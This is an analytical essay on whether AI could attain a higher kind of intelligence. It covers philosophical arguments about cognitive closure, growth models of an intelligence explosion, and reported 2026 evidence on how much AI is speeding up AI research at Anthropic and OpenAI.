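In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human understanding does have limits. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons still exist and other minds can understand them. McGinn calls this relative closure. Closure would be absolute if no possible mind could understand the theory. A higher kind of intelligence requires only that people are relatively closed to something.

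Noam Chomsky had already drawn a similar line between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that our minds are epistemically bounded, meaning that there are thoughts we cannot have. He also argued that nobody can learn a truly new basic concept. If so, the concepts a mind starts with would determine its bounds.

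McGinn's general reason is that any mind must work in some particular way, and it would be surprising if that way suited every problem. He gives the example of a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours does, with every idea copied from something perceived. Such a mind could never think of an atom. It might study chemical reactions forever and remain puzzled, because more observations would only give it more ideas of things it could perceive.

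McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. We can look inward and find our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain, and when we look at the brain we see only cells and processes laid out in space. We form concepts of things we can't perceive, usually by extending concepts of things we can, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. But he argues that extending our concepts of what we observe in the brain can't give us a concept of whatever makes it conscious.

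In a footnote he adds that more intelligence of the usual sort would not help. Our descendants would still be unable to solve the problem, however large their brains became, if they formed concepts the same way we do. If closure works this way, an AI would need a new way of forming concepts to get past such a limit, and making it bigger or running more copies of it would not be enough.

#### Objections to closure

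The historical record gives some reason to doubt the closure thesis. John Locke believed that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke seems to have been wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, complains that the thesis fits badly with intellectual history and is an intuition rather than an argument. Even Fodor was unsure whether it applies to consciousness. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of McGinn's essays for the London Review of Books, he observed that problems which looked hopeless have sometimes been solved once somebody had a good idea.

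Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find a gap in McGinn's reasoning. His evidence is that consciousness bewilders us, but they say this bears only on whether we can grasp a true theory intuitively, not on whether we can produce one. We might one day have the correct theory and still find it baffling.

This is a fair criticism of McGinn, but it is a weaker argument that no higher kind of intelligence exists. The person with pencil and paper, as in the case Vlerick and Boudry describe, has a true theory written down but does not grasp it. Such a person might use the theory to make predictions, but a mind that grasped it could also judge where it applies, extend it to new cases and repair it when it failed. If no human could ever do these things, that mind would still differ from ours in kind.

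The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against comparing the limits of our understanding to those of animals. A monkey doesn't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it doesn't understand the questions either, so electrons don't puzzle it. We understand questions about consciousness and free will well enough to be puzzled by them. Dennett concluded that our relation to these questions is different from the monkey's relation to physics.

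McGinn's example of the Humean mind already contains an answer, because that mind can see that chemical reactions need explaining and still be unable to explain them. But the example is invented, and the nearest real case he gives is children, who usually outgrow the inability. Dennett's point weakens the argument from animals for the particular mysteries on McGinn's list, but not for any questions we cannot even ask, which would no more puzzle us than electrons puzzle the monkey.

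Deutsch rejects all limits on explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that believing in a realm only superhumans can explain is like believing in the supernatural. One could claim that anything was beyond us, he argues, so the claim needs an explanation of why it holds in the particular case. Mathematics has such explanations in its proofs that some statements are undecidable. Even these limits do not worry him, because if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, we could still name the function and study its properties.

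His demand for an explanation is reasonable, and it counts against anyone who says only that our brains evolved on the savannah and must have limits somewhere. But McGinn offers an explanation, whether or not it is correct. The charge of supernaturalism is weaker. Monkeys cannot grasp the theory of electrons, yet it describes ordinary causes, and a theory that people cannot grasp could do the same. Deutsch would say that people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers, but that is the premise in dispute.

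### Explanations that only another mind could grasp

In his London Review of Books piece, Fodor asks how an explanation of consciousness that only God could follow would differ from having no explanation at all. This question is hard for McGinn, but it is easier to answer when the mind that can follow the explanation is an AI, because we can give an AI tasks.

Suppose an AI predicts which new materials will conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature, and laboratories confirm fifty predictions in a row. Its explanation runs to a million pages. Physicists can check any single line, but after years of study none of them can say why the next material will work. They would have good evidence of an explanation they had not grasped, but they would not know that they could never grasp it, because someone might still find a shorter version or a better way to teach it.

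Deutsch expects brain implants to keep people level with such a system. Harris doubts that they would arrive in time. An AI that thought a million times faster than we do would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week, and it might be easier to build than an implant that could keep up with it. Deutsch replies that slower versions of the technology would come first, and people could use them to improve their own thinking. Universality does not help to settle this disagreement about engineering.

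An implant that only adds memory is much like a notebook, but one that supplies a new way of forming concepts does for a person what Deutsch's surgery would do for a chimpanzee. The person might then understand everything that the AI does, but they could not have done so without the implant.

An AI could therefore have abilities of a higher kind, in the practical sense used in the working test, even if every mind has the same repertoire in principle. Deutsch and McGinn disagree about the stronger claim that people could understand every explanation with unlimited time and memory, without changing how they form concepts. Settling that disagreement would require a theory of how minds come up with explanations, which nobody has.

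## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

If a higher kind of intelligence is possible, the usual candidate for producing it is an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good argued for one in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes in full. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design even better ones. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

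The reasoning works for one step. If people managed to design the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can presumably design something better than itself. The same goes for its successor. But Good doesn't say how large the steps would be, and ever smaller steps may add up to little improvement.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the argument into premises:

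1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing gets in the way, such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation to build the machines. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI and decades for the later stages, so his conclusion doesn't depend on an explosion happening within months.

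The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on his proportionality thesis, which says that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument depends on this premise more than any other. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, which makes it 10% better at design, so that its successor is 10% more intelligent again. After 73 generations, intelligence has risen a thousandfold. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

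Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries on his paper in a special journal issue focused on it.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The definitions above partly answer this, but they only rank minds. The proportionality thesis needs a numerical scale, on which "10% more intelligent" has a meaning. Ord shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo rating, the standard score for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed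 opponent.

Chalmers argued that we could avoid part of this problem by replacing the general notion of intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, provided that the other abilities we care about rise along with it. Growth models use only the first half of this proposal. Modellers pick something measurable that feeds back into research and ask whether it would accelerate.

### A simple growth model

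The quantity is usually efficiency, A, which measures how much AI work a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the return on research effort, and is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of A falls as A rises.

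If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, the amount of labour rises in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives

$$\dot{A} = k A^{1+d}, \qquad d = \lambda - \beta$$

where k is a constant. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so d is 0.2. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, but ideas have become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. The net effect is a growth rate 15% higher, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 of the time of the last. If the two values are the other way round, d is −0.2 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

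The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| d | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In all three cases A doubles ten times, which multiplies it by about a thousand, but after that the cases diverge sharply. With d = 0.2, an endless series of doublings takes only about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling, so A would become infinite in less than eight years. With d = −0.2, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

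In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove a more general version. If A's growth rate is at least a fixed multiplier times A raised to a power greater than 1, A becomes infinite by a calculable date. If the power is 1 or less and the multiplier stays bounded, A does not become infinite in finite time. They suggest estimating the power from records that companies already keep, such as computing use and benchmark scores. Ord doubts that such estimates can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached yet.

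### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields per acre grew more slowly.

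These figures show that β is above zero, which the growth model already assumes. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, so we need to know how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how much extra research effort helps.

One of Thorstad's examples is less discouraging on this point. Moore's law is the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years. To sustain that rate from 1971 to 2014, the industry put in far more labour and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. That increase in effort amounts to about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. In Jones's model, steady growth under these conditions implies that β is only about a fifth of λ. If better chips had supplied proportionately more researchers, progress would have accelerated.

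This calculation counts only researchers as an input to chip progress, which also needs expensive factories. It also leaves out drug research, where the decline was much worse, and AI research may resemble one of these fields more than the other.

Thorstad's better objection is that fast growth must last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. An explosion on the scale that Chalmers and others describe would need growth to continue while intelligence rose by several factors of ten. Evidence that d is positive this year would not show that it will stay positive for ten doublings.

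He also asks what is supposed to be growing. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies hardware capacity by about 33 million, but it is hard to say in what sense machines became 33 million times more intelligent. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thinks that each improvement in hardware has added less intelligence than the one before. If so, a runaway rise in efficiency might produce only a modest rise in intelligence.

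### Returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks the central question is how much intelligence a mind can gain by using its intelligence to design better minds. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection kept favouring better brains for millions of years, which suggests to him that further improvements remained useful. Evolution did not get better at designing brains as it went, but an AI working on its own design would. He concludes that the gain is probably large.

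The evolutionary record is evidence against the idea that improvement stalled in brains close to ours. But it shows that better brains helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, while the growth model depends on how much they would help in designing the next brain. The record also doesn't show how much harder each improvement was to find. If much of the human advantage came from accumulated culture, the brain improvements may also have been smaller than the results suggest.

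The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that people who expect an explosion misunderstand intelligence. He thought that a mind is always adapted to particular problems and depends on its body, surroundings and culture. He also argued that no single person could design an AI more intelligent than people, because such work takes a whole civilisation. He added that self-improving systems such as science already exist and don't explode. Science makes roughly steady progress even though the effort scientists put into it grows exponentially.

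When Chollet wrote this, AI systems did very little AI research. They now do a good deal of it inside the kind of larger system he described, with laboratories, colleagues and a store of published knowledge. His point about civilisation is therefore now a weak argument against recursive self-improvement (RSI), which mostly happens in laboratories anyway. Nobody has yet shown an AI designing a more capable successor without human help, so that part of his essay still holds. His claim that science progresses steadily has the same problem as Elo ratings, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. His prediction of bottlenecks is better supported, because AI systems still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

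### The time each cycle takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the next. Ord's main correction is that a real loop moves in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test an AI model before it can help with its successor. He calls the length of this process the generation time, a term used in studying populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

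If each cycle takes three months, only four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become. If the cycles instead take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote, the point at which A becomes infinite, only if the cycle time falls towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. The gain per cycle need not grow, as long as A would pass every limit if the cycles went on forever.

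The cycles can shorten towards zero too slowly to produce an asymptote. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit.

This changes the example with d = 0.2. The eleventh doubling would take three months, about as long as a large training run can take today, and the twenty-first would take about three weeks. To keep to the curve, the laboratory would have to train models much faster or get several doublings from each new model. Even with very large gains per model, it would not reach infinity unless the cycles kept getting shorter.

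Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own harness in seconds, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. He describes one plausible course in which growth speeds up as machines replace people and cycles shorten, becomes exponential when cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

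The correction rules out an infinity that few people expected, but it does much less to rule out dangerously fast progress. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, we would get a decade's progress every year.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make further ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each of these two routes and add the results. If the total is more than 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs. In the simple growth model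 the total is 1 + d, so the condition is that d is positive.

They then rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and get a value of about 6.5. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.
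- **The effect of capability on research.** Nobody has measured this directly. Given the other two values, each extra index point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

In other words, when efficiency doubles, the AI has to become useful enough to roughly double research effort as well.

For the present value, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The index has risen 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so they estimate a productivity gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, so the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. They think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

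However, 9% is an average over the whole period. If AI has recently become much more useful in research, the latest points may be worth considerably more, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising. The required gain per point could also have risen above 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than efficiency, the return on research has fallen and the required gain is higher. Cunningham and colleagues' judgement that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on a single survey and a few old growth rates.

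Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by another route. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here a is the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below. If we ignore delays, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the number is above 1 exactly when d is positive.

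The length of each cycle limits how fast this growth can be. If a small advantage doubles with each cycle and a cycle takes half a year, the advantage can grow at most fourfold in a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime.

Burtsev shows that acceleration can be temporary. In one of his scenarios, the number starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 as more AI work gets through to the next system, and falls back as progress becomes harder. General AI still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast.

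He also shows why measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together their number is 1.2, so each could correctly conclude that its own loop was fading while the industry as a whole accelerated.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also lists bottlenecks among his reasons for doubt, and Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck could stop an acceleration that had already begun. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. AI researchers cut the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other. Training now needs just over half as much computing power as before, and further work on the improved process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The acceleration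 stalls unless AI also starts to speed up progress on the other process.

The shortage could equally be of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) considers how long experiments take. A more intelligent researcher picks better hypotheses to test, but each test still takes as long. In his simulation, one researcher recognises the best available hypothesis every time, and another does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. The first is never more than ten times faster than the second. It needs about 9 units of time when tests are quick and about 900 when each test takes a hundred times as long.

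Luuk accepts that this limit is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, but testing some ideas about how to train a large model requires a large training run, which takes computing power and time.

These bottlenecks show why Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", though they don't show that an explosion is impossible. A machine could be better than people at every part of AI research and still make slow progress, because the work depended on something that intelligence alone could not supply.

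### The premise needed for a change of kind

Even if all the obstacles were overcome, d stayed positive and A rose a millionfold, the models would describe only a very large increase on one scale. Given enough copies or time, the original system might still be able to do everything the improved one could.

Chalmers's definition of AI++ hides this step. A human is not a million times a mouse in any useful sense, since no number of mice could do algebra. When he describes AI++ as being as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, he seems to describe a difference of kind. The proportionality thesis supplies only repeated increases in degree. To get from one to the other, the argument needs a further premise:

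*Among the changes that the loop finds and keeps, at least one adds an ability of a higher kind relative to the earlier system.*

This premise could fail if there is no such ability left to gain, as Deutsch believes. It could also fail if the ability exists but the loop never finds the change that would add it, or finds the change and discards it because the selection criterion does not reward it.

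We cannot tell from the growth models which of these is right. In Burtsev's model, a new design or scientific insight can raise the limit on what research can achieve, but the equations do not describe where the design or insight comes from. He calls his capability measure a local measure of research ability, not a universal measure of intelligence. Luuk's perfect researcher chooses the best hypothesis from a list someone else supplied, and it cannot add a new kind of hypothesis to the list, however intelligent it becomes.

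Ord gives an example in which an AI's score could even become infinite without the AI gaining a new kind of ability. The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. An AI that never made a mistake on such tasks would have an infinite score. Ord points out that it might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from few examples, or be creative, because the tasks don't test for these abilities.

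Chalmers suggests that other abilities would rise along with the self-amplifying one, but this does not fill the gap in the argument, because two abilities can rise together for years and then diverge. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from broader ones. The narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not, for example because the latter need data that the self-improvement loop does not produce.

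They also describe how the further premise might come true. An AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use. This ability could spread quickly from narrow tasks to broad ones. It still might not amount to a new kind of intelligence, since a system that learns faster may only be saving time. It would if the system could form ideas that the old one would never have reached, however many examples it had.

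## What AI's share in AI research showed by late 2026

When Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, they had little evidence besides a survey of Anthropic's engineers. On 5 November 2026, METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, published better evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

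Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was for well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success. They were very unsure of it, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not try the unreleased models. The scores mattered a great deal because the public record gives a different impression. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump and otherwise a steady pace. The newer internal models make that reading much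 harder to defend.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and each model a capability, C, and chooses the values that best fit the scores. In the usual version, the expected score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, and to plot their capability against time. On this plot, Anthropic's line has risen 1.9 times as steeply since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one.

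Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark adds about as much to C as going from 50% to 67%. This makes sense if most tasks are moderately difficult and a few are extremely hard, because the last few points then require a much better model. If the tasks were spread evenly from easy to hard, going from 98% to 99% would take no more improvement than going from 50% to 51%.

The result depends on an assumption about how hard the tasks are, and Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of its benchmarks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

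| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 or 3) |

METR gives two possible explanations for the third row. The main analysis may underrate Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Another possibility is that Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025.

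The overall judgement rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers then have to trust METR about the strongest part of its case. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer there.

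On the published evidence alone, it seems likely that progress sped up and much less certain that it doubled.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. It made a very uncertain guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor, but the staff had no agreed view.

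If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be about 1.2. The guess therefore implies that AI's extra help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and were judging their own work, not the company's progress.

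The two figures could both be true. Suppose desk work takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes the other 40%. If AI makes the desk work twelve times as fast, the project still takes 45% as long as before, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast. Waiting for training runs then takes about 89% of the project's time.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a note on its survey of AI use, METR (2026) explains that workers with AI often take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A researcher who used to draw two graphs by hand might now ask for forty. The researcher gets graphs twenty times faster, but most of them add little. METR therefore thinks that questions about speed probably overstate AI's value, although people find questions about value harder to answer.

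An earlier claim of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues used, met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff could work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

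Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. In one such model, 1% more code yields 0.5% more research if everything else is unchanged, so eight times as much code yields 2.8 times as much research.

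Kwa's calculation explicitly assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. That is doubtful because AI can very easily produce long-winded code, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Still, the calculation gives some support for a gain of around two without relying on anyone's opinion of their own work.

#### What the AI was doing

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now they try far more ideas.

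A laboratory that tries ten times as many ideas is more likely to stumble on a change that adds a higher kind of ability, if such a change exists. AI assistance has so far made the search faster, but because people still propose most of the ideas, many of the extra experiments may be variations on what they would have tried anyway.

#### Whether the speed-up will continue

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. If AI doubles a laboratory's pace once and then remains equally useful, the laboratory makes six years of progress in three years. If the pace doubles again in the second year and again in the third, it makes fourteen. The two cases look the same after one year, and METR had about one year of data to compare with the earlier trend.

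METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

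Anthropic also seems to be training models in quick succession. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. The runs may have overlapped, so these dates do not give the length of a cycle in Ord's sense. The third model can only have benefited from the second if the second was ready in time to help design or train it.

### The companies' own thresholds

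Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates pieces of the company's AI research and development by how independently Claude does them. At one of the upper levels, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. According to Anthropic, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures warrant some caution.

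If METR is right that AI cannot yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, the quarter of the work that Claude leads probably supplies less than a quarter of the progress. The trend is also hard to extend, because the first quarter of the work to be handed over was presumably the easiest. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, does extend it. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, he has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

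OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a percentage. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

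The definition of High does not require a new kind of intelligence, only the equivalent of more people doing a human job. A model could reach even the Critical level through speed alone.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, also sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's figures.

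METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish did not say whether he agreed, but promised that Anthropic would explain in the coming weeks where it stood in relation to its policy.

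The measurement is far too imprecise to tell a pace of 1.9 from one of 2.1, and nothing changes in the research itself when the pace passes two.

### Two research projects without human help

METR asked how much AI helps researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could do the research themselves. The agents had six days and a research budget to work on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work.

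The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. This suggests that the agents were better at getting experiments to run than at the parts of research that are hard to grade, such as deciding which experiments would answer the question and judging what the results showed.

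Using unpublished papers was a good choice because the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The authors also knew the questions well enough to notice a shallow answer, but people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer. Two projects are very few, and companies have released stronger models since July.

The result fits METR's account of AI as a capable assistant. An AI that does all of the engineering can greatly speed up people's research if they supply the questions and the judgement, but it might produce very little on its own.

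Kirgis and colleagues' results don't show whether the agents lack a capability or only have a weak one. A beginning doctoral student would probably fail the same test, and a few years of practice usually fixes that. If longer runs, better tools or more training on research projects also bring the agents up to standard, the gap was one of degree. Repeated failure despite all of these would be some evidence of a deeper limit, but only relative to human researchers, who already have the ability. It would not be evidence about abilities beyond human ones.

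### How far researchers disagree

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. In their terms, his estimate would mean that doubling the efficiency of AI makes research only 7% to 15% more productive, compared with about 50% on their figures.

METR's study came out two months later, and a near doubling of the pace within a year suggests a stronger loop than Naam described. But METR's range is wide. If the true acceleration is close to 1.3 and other causes account for part of it, Naam's estimate could still be roughly right.

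Others expect much more. A paper published in the same month discusses extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper calls these extrapolations tentative, and they reach far beyond the data. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours.

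*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They largely agreed that AI would go from being a tool to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

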